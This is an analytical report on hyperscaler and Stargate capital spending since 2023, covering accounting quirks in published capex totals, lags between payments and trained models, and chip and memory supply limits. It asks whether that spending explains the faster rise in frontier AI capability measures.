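# Hyperscaler capital spending since 2023 and the pace of frontier AI progress

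## What is being compared, and what would count as a steeper trend?

Since 2023, the companies that run the world's largest data centers have been spending on them at a pace unprecedented in their industry. Over roughly the same years, several measures of what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do began to rise faster. The spending may be the cause, but several steps lie between spending money and getting a better model, and even an enormous increase in spending could leave the trend unchanged.

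Spending here means capital expenditure, or capex, which is the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The main spenders are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers worldwide. In this report they are Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, though some counts add Oracle. Another spender is Stargate, the data-center venture that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI, reports in *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* that the combined capex of the four companies and Oracle grew by about 70% a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, reaching nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. Totals from different sources rarely match exactly, partly because some companies count finance leases (long leases that the accounts treat like purchases) and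 others do not.

The evidence on capability comes mainly from two series. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which Epoch AI estimates from results on dozens of benchmarks, the field's standard tests. The 50% time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In both series, the relevant trend is that of frontier models, those at or near the highest measured capability when released. According to Epoch AI, the ECI's growth rate rose by 90% in April 2024, and the time horizon's rose by 40% in October 2024.

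### From a payment to a released model

A company first pays for chips and for buildings with power and cooling. The chips supply usable compute once they are installed and running. Analysts measure the compute that goes into a model in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's performance relative to one Nvidia H100. An AI developer divides the compute it can get among several uses. Training compute produces a model through pretraining on large amounts of data and through reinforcement learning, where the model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. Some compute goes to experiments on new methods, and a good deal is inference compute, which runs finished models for customers. A model appears on public capability charts only after the developer releases it.

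Growth can be lost at any of these steps. Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* reported in spring 2026 that memory chip prices were soaring and that everything from fiber-optic cable to electric power was in short supply, so hyperscalers had to wait or pay more. When Meta raised its 2026 capex plan to as much as $145 billion, rising component prices accounted for part of the increase, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. That part of the increase bought no extra computing. Compute can also grow faster than the budget that pays for it, because newer chips usually do more arithmetic per dollar.

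Only some of the hyperscalers' chips are used for frontier models. The five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. But the top developers do not use most of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their holdings faster than the world total has grown, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis. Hyperscaler capex therefore grows at a different rate from the compute behind frontier models. The growth rate of frontier compute is the one that bears on the capability trend, and it is much harder to find out.

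The lag is the time between a spending decision or a payment and the release of a model that uses what the money bought. A data center that a company paid for in 2026 cannot explain a model released in 2024.

### Level, slope and steepening

A new record on the ECI raises the level of frontier capability but does not by itself show that the trend has steepened. The slope is the number of points the frontier gains per year, so new models can keep setting records while the slope stays constant. The trend steepens only when the yearly gain increases. The date at which a fitted line changes slope is its breakpoint.

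The ECI has risen a great deal since late 2024, but at a steady rate. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has since advanced in a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this training. The best score rose from about 137 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to about 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The steady rise over those 21 months isn't evidence of acceleration, but the difference between 6 and 14 points a year might be.

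For time horizons, the slope is the number of doublings a year, because horizons grow by multiplication while the ECI grows by addition. A shorter doubling time means a steeper slope. On a chart with ordinary axes, a quantity that doubles every seven months curves upward ever more steeply even though its growth rate is constant, which is easy to mistake for acceleration. On a logarithmic axis, the same data form a straight line, and a real acceleration appears as an upward bend.

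It is harder to tell a steeper trend from a one-time jump, after which progress continues from a higher level at its old rate. Reasoning models seem to have brought both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports a single jump in their performance and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. The same ambiguity came up in November 2026, when METR published an assessment of AI-assisted research at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could support a case for a single jump, at the model called Mythos, with no other change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models that METR could include rule this out.

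Statistical tests can report an acceleration where there is none. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier scores, estimated the breakpoint from the data, and checked whether the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio. When they ran the same test on artificial data with no acceleration, it still reported one in 38% of cases on average, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions they tried. They recommend treating a positive result as a reason to look more closely, which seems right. A breakpoint in one series is weak evidence by itself, and its exact month is less certain than its existence.

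### Why a surge in dollars need not steepen anything

Benchmark capability appears to rise with the logarithm of training compute: each multiplication of compute by ten adds about the same number of points. Call that number b, and let compute grow by a factor G every year, from a starting value C₀. After t years compute is C₀ × G^t, and its logarithm is log10(C₀) + t × log10(G). The time t enters only as a multiplier, so the score climbs in a straight line, and its slope is

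annual rise in score = b × log10(G)

Dollars do not appear in the formula, and neither does the amount of compute. Only its growth factor does.

In an invented example, a developer starts with 1 unit of compute and a score of 100, and every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. The table gives the score for three histories, with compute in brackets.

| Year | Tenfold growth every year | One extra tenfold step in year 2 | Hundredfold growth from year 2 on |
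|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (1) | 100 (1) | 100 (1) |
| 1 | 110 (10) | 110 (10) | 110 (10) |
| 2 | 120 (100) | 130 (1,000) | 130 (1,000) |
| 3 | 130 (1,000) | 140 (10,000) | 150 (100,000) |
| 4 | 140 (10,000) | 150 (100,000) | 170 (10,000,000) |

With tenfold growth every year, the developer adds 9 units of compute in year 1, 90 in year 2 and 900 in year 3, and gains 10 points each time. The line stays straight even though each year's purchase is much larger than any before it. The one extra step permanently raises the line by 10 points but doesn't change its slope. Only the lasting change from tenfold to hundredfold growth doubles the slope. In year 2, though, an observer could not tell which of the two had happened, because the score is 130 either way.

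Doubling the slope requires squaring the old growth factor, whatever the starting value of G, which is a demanding condition. The trend steepens only if the growth rate of compute rises, so capex that grows by a steady 70% a year gives no reason to expect a steeper trend, however large the dollar amounts.

The formula leaves out algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability from the same compute. Ho and colleagues include it as a separate term that rises over time. (They write k for the effect of compute per unit of natural logarithm and use b for algorithms, so 2.3 times their k corresponds to the b above.) On their scale, the frontier gained about 0.55 units a year, and they estimate that algorithms alone would have delivered about 0.3 units a year with compute held fixed. The uncertainty is wide, from 0.1 to 0.5, mostly because they could estimate k only from three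 families of Meta's Llama models, which give different values. Whatever the exact figure, faster algorithmic progress can steepen the trend while compute keeps growing at the same rate.

Algorithmic progress also depends on compute, because researchers need compute to test ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the time horizon as a function of training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality. Algorithmic quality improves with experimental compute, but at a rate that falls as ideas get harder to find. Its growth rate eventually settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, the growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of total research compute, so halving one halves the other. In this model, spending affects the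 trend more than the simple formula implies, because it raises both training compute and algorithmic quality.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the model. It assumes that compute, not research labor, limits algorithmic progress, so it excludes the case in which AI systems speed up research without more chips. It also starts from the observation that time horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, doubling about every seven months, which contradicts the claim that growth accelerated in 2024. Whitfill and colleagues checked one prediction on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found a roughly linear relation between log compute and log horizon, with some flattening at the top, but they do not call this result decisive. If horizon growth did accelerate in 2024 while compute growth held steady, then either strict proportionality is wrong or a factor the model omits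 changed the trend.

### The possible findings

Several answers are open, and they need not exclude each other. What bent the line in 2024 may differ from what bent it later.

The spending may have steepened the trend, but only if the compute used for frontier training and experiments began growing by a larger factor each year than before. This faster growth must have started early enough for the lag to pass before the breakpoint, and the change must have been large enough to provide the extra growth that a doubled slope requires.

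The spending may instead have kept the old trend going. In the table, staying on the straight line costs more every year, and the line would flatten for a developer who stopped paying. Epoch AI expects something like this across the whole industry. Once the top developers hold a much larger share of the world's compute, their growth will depend on total chip production, and continued scaling would require the buildout to accelerate from a level already near $1 trillion a year. The spending could be indispensable to progress without making any trend steeper, so evidence of its effect has to come from estimates of what would have happened without the money.

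The spending may also not have affected progress yet, because the data centers are unfinished or the models are still in training. Current data can't distinguish a delayed effect from no effect. Analysts can make this explanation testable by setting the expected lag in advance, based on construction and training times, and then checking whether the trend steepens on schedule.

The steepening may also have come from something other than spending. Reasoning models are the obvious candidate for 2024, though Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and the habit of reasoning at length all arrived within the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. For the period since October 2025, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause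 the speed-up at Anthropic. METR credits most of it to the use of AI in research. Such causes are not always separate from spending, however. A developer can move compute into a newly productive use such as reinforcement learning and get a steeper trend for as long as the shift lasts, even if its total compute keeps growing at the same rate as before. The post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027 for this reason, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of compute spending.

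Lastly, some of the steepening may come from how progress is measured. ECI points have no natural size. The essay *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, whose spacing depends on modelling assumptions. A different spacing could make the same history look straighter or more curved. The choice of tasks also matters. Of the four measures that Epoch AI examined, the three that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, an index built from a coding benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The comparison also depends on the earlier period. Epoch AI warns that ECI values from before 2023 are very uncertain. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says growth between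 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the later speed-up is a return to normal.

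## How much have the large cloud companies and Stargate spent since 2023?

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $154 billion on capex in 2023, $416 billion in 2025 and more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The growth rate of these totals matters more for the capability trend than their size, and it depends considerably on the starting year.

The table gives company-wide capex in billions of dollars, by calendar year.

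| Period | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 63.6 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 28.5 | 156 |
| 2023 | 52.7 | 32.3 | 28.1 | 41.3 | 154 |
| 2024 | 83.7 | 52.6 | 39.2 | 75.6 | 251 |
| 2025 | 134.7 | 91.5 | 72.2 | 118.0 | 416 |
| January–September 2026 | about 179 | 132.0 | 85.8 | 118.1 | over 515 |
| 2026 guidance, as of October | 220 | 195–205 | 135–145 | 170 | 720–740 |

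The entries for 2022 and 2023 come mostly from the companies' own accounts. Amazon and Alphabet (2024) list purchases of property and equipment in their cash-flow statements, and Meta publishes a capex total with its results. Microsoft's calendar-year spending is harder to establish because its financial year ends in June. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, the tenth annual count from a blog that tracks cloud spending, estimates that Microsoft spent $118 billion in calendar 2025. It gives Microsoft's growth as 45% in 2023, 83% in 2024 and 56% in 2025, and working back from $118 billion at those rates gives the entries for 2022 to 2024. The same method gives the 2024 figures for Amazon and Alphabet.

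The table's 2026 figures follow Charles Fitzgerald's blog. In *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), he counts $78.7 billion at Amazon in the third quarter, $51.4 billion at Alphabet and $34.9 billion at Meta. With Microsoft's $45.2 billion, the total is just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Business Standard's editorial *AI capex boom* (2026) cites an analysts' count of $207 billion, up 83% from $113 billion. The editorial calls this AI-related capex, but a total so close to the companies' entire capital spending must also include things like Amazon's warehouses. Finance leases probably explain the $3 billion gap between the two counts, since Fitzgerald adds them for Amazon.

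The four companies raised their 2026 plans mostly in the first half of the year. In January the plans totaled a little over $640 billion. After the first-quarter results the total rose to $725 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion*, and it has hardly changed since. In October Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, while Microsoft cut its plan by the same amount because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that the delays also kept Microsoft's third-quarter spending below analysts' forecasts.

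Amazon's $220 billion in the guidance row is a plan for cash capex, whereas its $179 billion for January to September is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' spending. Fitzgerald's total includes finance leases, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Subtracting one from the other would leave Amazon only about $41 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly half of what it spent in the third. Either the leases are large or Amazon will exceed its plan. In both cases, total spending for the year will probably end above Fitzgerald's range, and Business Standard's figure of close to $750 billion may be more accurate.

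### Why published totals disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from finance leases. Epoch AI found that companies count them differently in their reported capex. Microsoft includes the value of new leases, Meta includes only the principal it repays, and Alphabet and Oracle include only cash purchases. If each company signed a $10 billion finance lease and repaid the principal evenly over 15 years, Microsoft would report $10 billion in the quarter when the lease began, Meta would report about $0.7 billion a year, and Alphabet and Oracle would report nothing.

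Microsoft's total also includes equipment it has received but not yet paid for. The company reported capex of $31.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026, when it paid $30.9 billion in cash for property and equipment and took on $4.7 billion of finance leases. Epoch AI's method of adding cash payments to new leases gives $35.6 billion, 12% more than Microsoft's reported figure. The gap nearly closes in the following quarter, so it matters more for quarterly totals than for annual ones.

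An accounting change can even remove leases from the capex total without any change to the buildings. In July 2026 Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centers from 15 to 25 years. Under US accounting rules, a lease usually counts as a finance lease if it covers most of an asset's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of Microsoft's future leases will be operating leases, which capex excludes. The company lowered its expected 2026 capex from about $190 billion to about $175 billion but said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* reported that Microsoft's forecast for July to September, $50 billion after the change, was about $6 billion below analysts' estimates. By October the full-year forecast was $170 billion, $20 billion less than in April, with about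 $15 billion of the difference due to the accounting change.

Meta keeps some construction off its books. A separate legal entity holds its Louisiana data center project, which Platformonomics put at $27 billion. Meta owns 20% of that entity and will record what it pays to use the buildings as operating costs. By October 2026 a Texas project had a similar arrangement, and Fitzgerald gives an expected cost of $41 billion for the two together. Because Meta's capex leaves out this construction, it understates the company's buildout.

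Amazon's total, on the other hand, overstates spending on data centers because it includes warehouses, trucks and a satellite network. Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $96.5 billion of the company's $134.7 billion in 2025, so the overstatement that year was almost $40 billion. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS spent $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion, or 65%, although Fitzgerald's text gives the share as over 73%.

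Spending totals also depend on which companies are counted. Epoch AI adds Oracle to the four, and Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) covers 20 cloud and internet firms, which spent $127 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Some companies' fiscal years also differ from the calendar year. Microsoft's first quarter of fiscal 2027 is July to September 2026, and Oracle's quarters don't line up with calendar quarters. Epoch AI assigns each one to the calendar quarter it overlaps most, so it counts Oracle's spending from September to November 2025 toward the fourth quarter.

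These differences change the totals a lot but the growth rates much less. Synergy's 20 companies spent 72% more in the second quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. If the table above counted only AWS's spending instead of all of Amazon's, the four-company total would grow by a little over 70% in both 2024 and 2025, compared with 63% and 66%.

### Growth before and after 2023

Epoch AI built its series to get around these definitions. For each quarter, it adds each company's cash payments for property and equipment to the value of its new finance leases, using figures from regulatory filings. It then fits a constant growth rate to the logarithm of the five-company total. From the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, the rate is 72% a year (90% interval: 66% to 78%), so spending doubled about every 15 months. Epoch AI rounds the growth rate to 70% in its headline summary. The series leaves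 out operating leases, and Epoch AI had to estimate some companies' finance leases indirectly.

Capital spending stayed on trend in early 2026. In February Epoch AI projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the actual figure at $156.1 billion, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter. Epoch AI calculated that the same trend would bring the five companies' spending to $770 billion for the whole year. October's guidance puts the four companies other than Oracle at $720–740 billion, so Oracle would have to spend $30–50 billion for the total to reach $770 billion.

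However, Epoch AI's fit begins near a low point. Total capex fell about 1% in 2023, from about $156 billion to about $154 billion. Microsoft's spending rose by nearly $13 billion and Alphabet's by less than $1 billion, but Amazon's purchases fell by almost $11 billion and Meta's spending by $4 billion. The total fell however one treats Amazon's finance leases, because Amazon took on less than $1 billion of new ones in each year. The other three companies together spent about 10% more than in 2022, so the total fell only because it includes Amazon.

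Capital spending picked up late in 2023, but not at every company at once. Alphabet spent $11.0 billion in the fourth quarter of 2023, up from $7.6 billion a year earlier. Its spending in the first quarter of 2024 was 91% higher than a year before, according to PortfolioSavvy's *Alphabet Inc. Quarterly Payments to Acquire Property, Plant, and Equipment*. Amazon and Meta still spent less in the fourth quarter of 2023 than in the same quarter of 2022. Meta's spending then nearly doubled, from $7.9 billion in the fourth quarter of 2023 to $14.8 billion in the fourth quarter of 2024. According to Platformonomics, even Google, with data centers around the world and an experienced purchasing operation, needed more than a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to noticeably speed up construction.

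The evidence for the years before 2023 is thinner. Voronoi, a site that publishes data charts, gives totals for the four companies of $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020, which is growth of 32% a year. Growth from Voronoi's 2015 figure to the table's $156 billion for 2022 averages about 31% a year. However, Voronoi seems to use a narrower definition of capital spending, because its total for 2024 is $224 billion, well below the table's $251 billion. If so, combining the two sources would overstate growth up to 2022. A range of 25% to 30% a year seems reasonable for the trend before 2023.

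The next table extends that trend from the 2022 total and compares it with what the four companies spent, in billions of dollars.

| Year | Actual or guided | Old trend at 25% a year | Old trend at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 154 | 195 | 202 |
| 2024 | 251 | 243 | 263 |
| 2025 | 416 | 304 | 342 |
| 2026 | 720–740 | 380 | 445 |

The large increase in 2024 only brought spending back to about where steady growth would have taken it. The companies spent $405 billion over 2023 and 2024 together, less than either version of the old trend implies. Their spending was clearly above the trend in 2025, and their 2026 plans are more than 60% above even the faster version.

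The growth rate therefore depends heavily on the starting year. Capex grew by an average of 39% a year from 2022 to 2025, and by 64% a year from 2023 to 2025. The higher figure fairly describes growth in those two years, but part of that growth made up for flat spending in 2023.

If capital spending used to grow 30% a year and now grows at Epoch AI's figure of 72%, its yearly growth factor rose from 1.30 to 1.72. A doubled slope requires the yearly growth factor of compute to be squared, and 1.72 is close to the square of 1.30, which is 1.69. This match is suggestive, but the condition applies to frontier developers' compute, for which company-wide capex is a loose proxy. Measured from 2022 to 2025, the growth factor is only 1.39, far below 1.69.

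Nearly all of the extra growth came from companies spending a larger share of their revenue on buildings and machines. The revenue of Synergy's 20 firms grew by about 10% a year on average over the four years to mid-2025, while their capex rose from under 9% of revenue in 2021 to over 16% in the first half of 2025. The shares are far higher among the four largest spenders, with Meta's capex reaching 44% of its revenue in 2025 and Microsoft's 39%. Those four companies and Oracle accounted for 13% of all capex by companies in the S&P 500 stock index in 2020 and 30% in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026), which reports that analysts on average expect 52% by 2028.

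### The shift toward AI chips

Nvidia's results suggest that the companies changed what they were buying in 2023, even though their total spending was flat. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, reported data-center revenue of about $15 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2023 and $47.5 billion for the next one. Its data-center revenue more than doubled in one quarter, from $4.3 billion in the three months to April 2023 to $10.3 billion in the three months to July.

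Nvidia attributed roughly half of its data-center sales in late 2023 to large cloud providers. If those providers also accounted for half of the year's increase, they spent about $16 billion more on Nvidia's products than the year before, equal to about a tenth of the four companies' capex. This estimate is rough because the cloud providers include firms outside the four. But the four companies' total capex did not grow, so the money for AI chips must largely have come from cuts elsewhere. Spending at individual companies fits this. According to Platformonomics, Meta reduced its capex while it reoriented toward AI, and AWS made an unprecedented cut in 2023 before doubling its spending the next year.

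Spending on AI computing therefore began to grow quickly in mid-2023, at least two quarters before total capex did. Using total capex to compare spending with model releases would date the start of this growth too late.

Microsoft's later results show the mix still changing. The company splits its capex into long-lived assets, mostly data centers, and short-lived ones, mostly processors. These include ordinary central processing units (CPUs) and the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI work. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that roughly half of the $34.9 billion total in the third quarter of 2025 went to CPUs and GPUs. The short-lived share was about two-thirds in the first half of 2026 and about three-quarters in the third quarter, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Short-lived spending therefore rose from about $17 billion to about $34 billion in a year,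 while total capex rose by 30%.

Part of this increase comes from higher memory and storage prices, so it does not show that AI compute purchases doubled. The July accounting change also raises the short-lived share by removing building leases from the total. Microsoft said in July that it was buying so many CPUs because customers were building products that need both AI and non-AI infrastructure. Alphabet gives a similar split for the third quarter of 2026, with about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending going to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centers. Neither company separates AI equipment from the rest, and Epoch AI notes that the exact AI share of hyperscaler capex is not public.

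### How much of the rise is price

In April 2026 Microsoft said that about $25 billion of the roughly $190 billion it then planned to spend in 2026 came from higher component prices. Microsoft had spent $118 billion in 2025, so higher prices accounted for 13% of the planned total and more than a third of the $72 billion increase. Without them, planned capital spending would have grown by 40% instead of 61%.

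Higher component prices had an even stronger effect from one quarter to the next. Microsoft expected its spending to rise from $31.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to just over $40 billion in the second, and attributed about $5 billion of the increase to component prices. Amy Hood, its chief financial officer, told analysts that the price effect fell mainly on short-lived assets. If two-thirds of the $190 billion was for such assets, higher prices accounted for about a fifth of Microsoft's planned spending on computing equipment.

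The other companies have disclosed less about component prices. Meta did not say how much of the $10 billion it added to its plan in April came from them. If prices made up the same 13% of all four companies' plans, that would be about $95 billion of the $725 billion total that Tom's Hardware reported in spring. Excluding that amount, growth over 2025 would be about 54%, compared with the reported 77%. The true figure could be much higher or lower, since Alphabet and Amazon design many of their own AI chips and may have different supply contracts.

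Even so, a plausible allowance for rising prices removes the apparent acceleration in 2026. Capex growth in dollars seems to have risen from 66% in 2025 to between 73% and 78% in 2026, based on October's guidance, but purchases may have grown more slowly than the year before. Newer chips provide more compute per dollar, which pushes compute growth up, so that growth has to be measured in chips rather than inferred from budgets.

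### Stargate

Stargate began as a spending plan, and the sums announced for it were not money already spent. On January 21, 2025, OpenAI announced that the new company intended to invest $500 billion over four years in U.S. data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first investors were the Japanese technology group SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

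Spread evenly over four years, $500 billion would be $125 billion a year, slightly less than Amazon alone spent in 2025. In September 2025 the partners named five more sites and said that planned capacity had reached nearly 7 gigawatts, with more than $400 billion of investment to follow over three years. Most of this came from OpenAI's agreement with Oracle, which OpenAI valued at more than $300 billion over five years.

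An agreement of that kind commits OpenAI to buy computing from Oracle over a long period. Oracle buys the servers and records the purchase as capex, while OpenAI records the rent it pays as an operating cost. The commitment is therefore not capex when OpenAI signs it, and most of it will not become OpenAI's capex later. A total that adds OpenAI's commitment to Oracle's capex counts the same servers twice.

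A published total includes Stargate spending only if it covers the company that did the spending. Epoch AI's series includes any Stargate equipment Oracle has bought, because Oracle is one of its five companies. The four-company figures from Fitzgerald and Business Standard exclude that equipment. Both may also omit the buildings. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe constructs the buildings and Oracle fills them with servers. If Oracle rents the buildings under an operating lease, its capex does not include them. None of these series includes sites that SoftBank finances.

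OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft raise the same problem outside Stargate. In spring 2026, Microsoft's backlog of signed commercial contracts was 99% larger than a year earlier, but only 26% larger without OpenAI. Microsoft fulfills such contracts with data centers it buys or leases, and the table at the start of this section already includes the purchases. The total OpenAI has promised to pay its suppliers therefore overlaps heavily with hyperscaler capex.

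None of the announced sums, including the $500 billion, shows how much the partners had spent on Stargate by late 2026. Calculating that would require combining the relevant parts of the accounts of Oracle, SoftBank, and each site's developers and lenders, then subtracting the payments they make to one another. For comparing spending with AI progress, it is safer to use Epoch AI's five-company series and add nothing for Stargate. This omits some buildings and SoftBank's sites but avoids counting any server twice.

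## How long does it take for money to become a trained model?

Chips that go into an existing data center can contribute to a released model about ten months after a company records the purchase. A new site took about two years from the first payment in the best-documented recent case, and a slow one could take four. These estimates are based on a handful of builds, because AI developers rarely publish when they began or finished training a model.

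### From an order to a working cluster

A large chip order takes roughly half a year to fill. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* cites waits of tens of weeks for Nvidia's H100, and Meta needed six months to add 10,000 older A100 chips to a research cluster. Manufacturing accounts for about four months. Epoch AI estimates that factories make the silicon that does the arithmetic roughly 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and join it to its memory roughly 8 weeks before. Developers can rent hundreds or a few thousand chips from cloud companies at a few days' notice, which was enough for frontier models until developers began to need tens of thousands at once.

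If the chips need a new building, constructing it takes longer than delivering them. Epoch AI estimates one to two years for a data center that holds hundreds of thousands of chips, and two to three years for a very large one with its own power plant. Builders shorten the wait by opening sites one building at a time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. Completing a campus can take much longer, and Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to need four to five years.

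Getting electricity can take even longer. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and the wait for a grid connection varies widely by location. Many developers burn natural gas, at least at first, because they can build gas plants fairly quickly. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI expects Stargate to draw more on the Texas grid later.

A finished building still needs months of work before it can be used. Epoch AI allows 150 days after the roof is complete for workers to fit out the interior, install the server racks and connect the network, and longer if satellite images show that cooling or power equipment is missing. Microsoft said on its July 2026 earnings call that it had cut the time between a GPU's delivery and its first live use by nearly half over the fiscal year.

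Epoch AI argues that total lead times grow with the size of a project, by about a year for every tenfold increase in compute. OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2-fold a year in mid-2025. At that rate a tenfold increase takes about three years, so lead times would lengthen by about four months each year. Two clusters planned a year apart would then come into use 16 months apart, and progress could slow even while spending grew steadily. The strength of this effect is unclear. Elsewhere in the same essay, Epoch uses eight months per tenfold increase as its baseline and four as a plausible alternative. Some large sites have also opened in under two years, which suggests that builders have offset at least some of the effect.

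### Training, testing and release

Training is the worst-documented step. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that pretraining its V3 model took less than two months. Larger models may need longer, and pretraining is followed by reinforcement learning, safety tests and preparing the model for customers. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. Competition has probably shortened this gap since, but no developer publishes enough dates to confirm it.

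New chips may contribute to a released model within a few months of delivery, because they don't have to run all of its training. A developer can pretrain a model on an older cluster and use the new chips for reinforcement learning. It can also move customers' requests to the new chips, which frees older ones for a training run already under way. The full benefit comes only with a model designed around the larger cluster.

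### When a payment enters capex

Companies generally record chips as capex at about the time they receive them. They order the chips months earlier, but an order is a commitment, not capex. Fitzgerald reports that at the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not begun. Its planned capex for the whole year was about $200 billion. Some of the commitments cover energy and inventory for sale, so not all of them will become capex.

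Spending on buildings follows a different schedule. A company that builds its own data center pays contractors as the work proceeds, and those payments count as capex even though the first chip may not arrive for another year. A company that includes the full value of finance leases in capex, as Microsoft does, records a lease when it begins, usually close to when the building or equipment is ready. Two companies can therefore open identical data centers on the same day and record the spending more than a year apart.

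No single lag fits all of Alphabet's capital spending for the third quarter of 2026, which was split 65% for servers and networking and 35% for data centers. Suppose that servers start running three months after Alphabet records them, and that a building takes 16 months from first payment to operation. If the building payments are spread evenly, the average building dollar is spent eight months before use. The average wait across all the spending is then 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 8, or just under five months. That is too long for the servers and too short for the buildings, and it covers only the time until the equipment runs, before any training.

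The costs of a single site divide in nearly the same way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion, or 68%, is computing hardware. A fast-growing company should have a larger building share, because it is already paying for the halls that will hold next year's bigger chip purchase. Alphabet's 35% is only slightly above the 32% for a single site. Leased buildings might explain the small gap, since operating leases don't appear in capex.

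Buildings also last longer than servers. Alphabet's servers generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centers 7 to 40 years. One building can house several generations of chips, so a company with room in its existing buildings can turn new money into compute quickly. Once those buildings are full, it has to wait for construction.

### How the limit moved from packaging to memory and power

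A company with a bigger budget can't buy more chips if the suppliers have none left to sell. An AI chip requires three main inputs that only a few companies can provide. The logic die does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory so closely that data can move between them at very high speed.

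Packaging was the main limit on the supply of AI chips at the start of the boom. In September 2023 the chairman of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes and packages most AI chips, blamed the shortage on packaging capacity. TSMC doesn't publish that capacity, but Epoch AI estimates from industry reports that it could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. (Each wafer carries multiple chips.) Capacity more than doubled in 2024, but Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together still used almost all of TSMC's output in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

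Packaging became easier to get during 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the tighter limit. Newer chips need far more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. US export controls removed Chinese buyers from the HBM market at the end of 2024, but American demand absorbed their share. By the second half of 2025, the four chip designers were using nearly all of the world's supply. Epoch AI names both packaging and HBM as the main bottlenecks for 2025 as a whole. Logic was less of a limit, because AI chips used only about 12% of advanced logic production and their designers could outbid phone and computer makers for more.

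All three HBM manufacturers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three. A major upgrade to a chip plant takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months to get the machines. If memory plants take as long, an expansion that began in 2025 would not help much before 2027.

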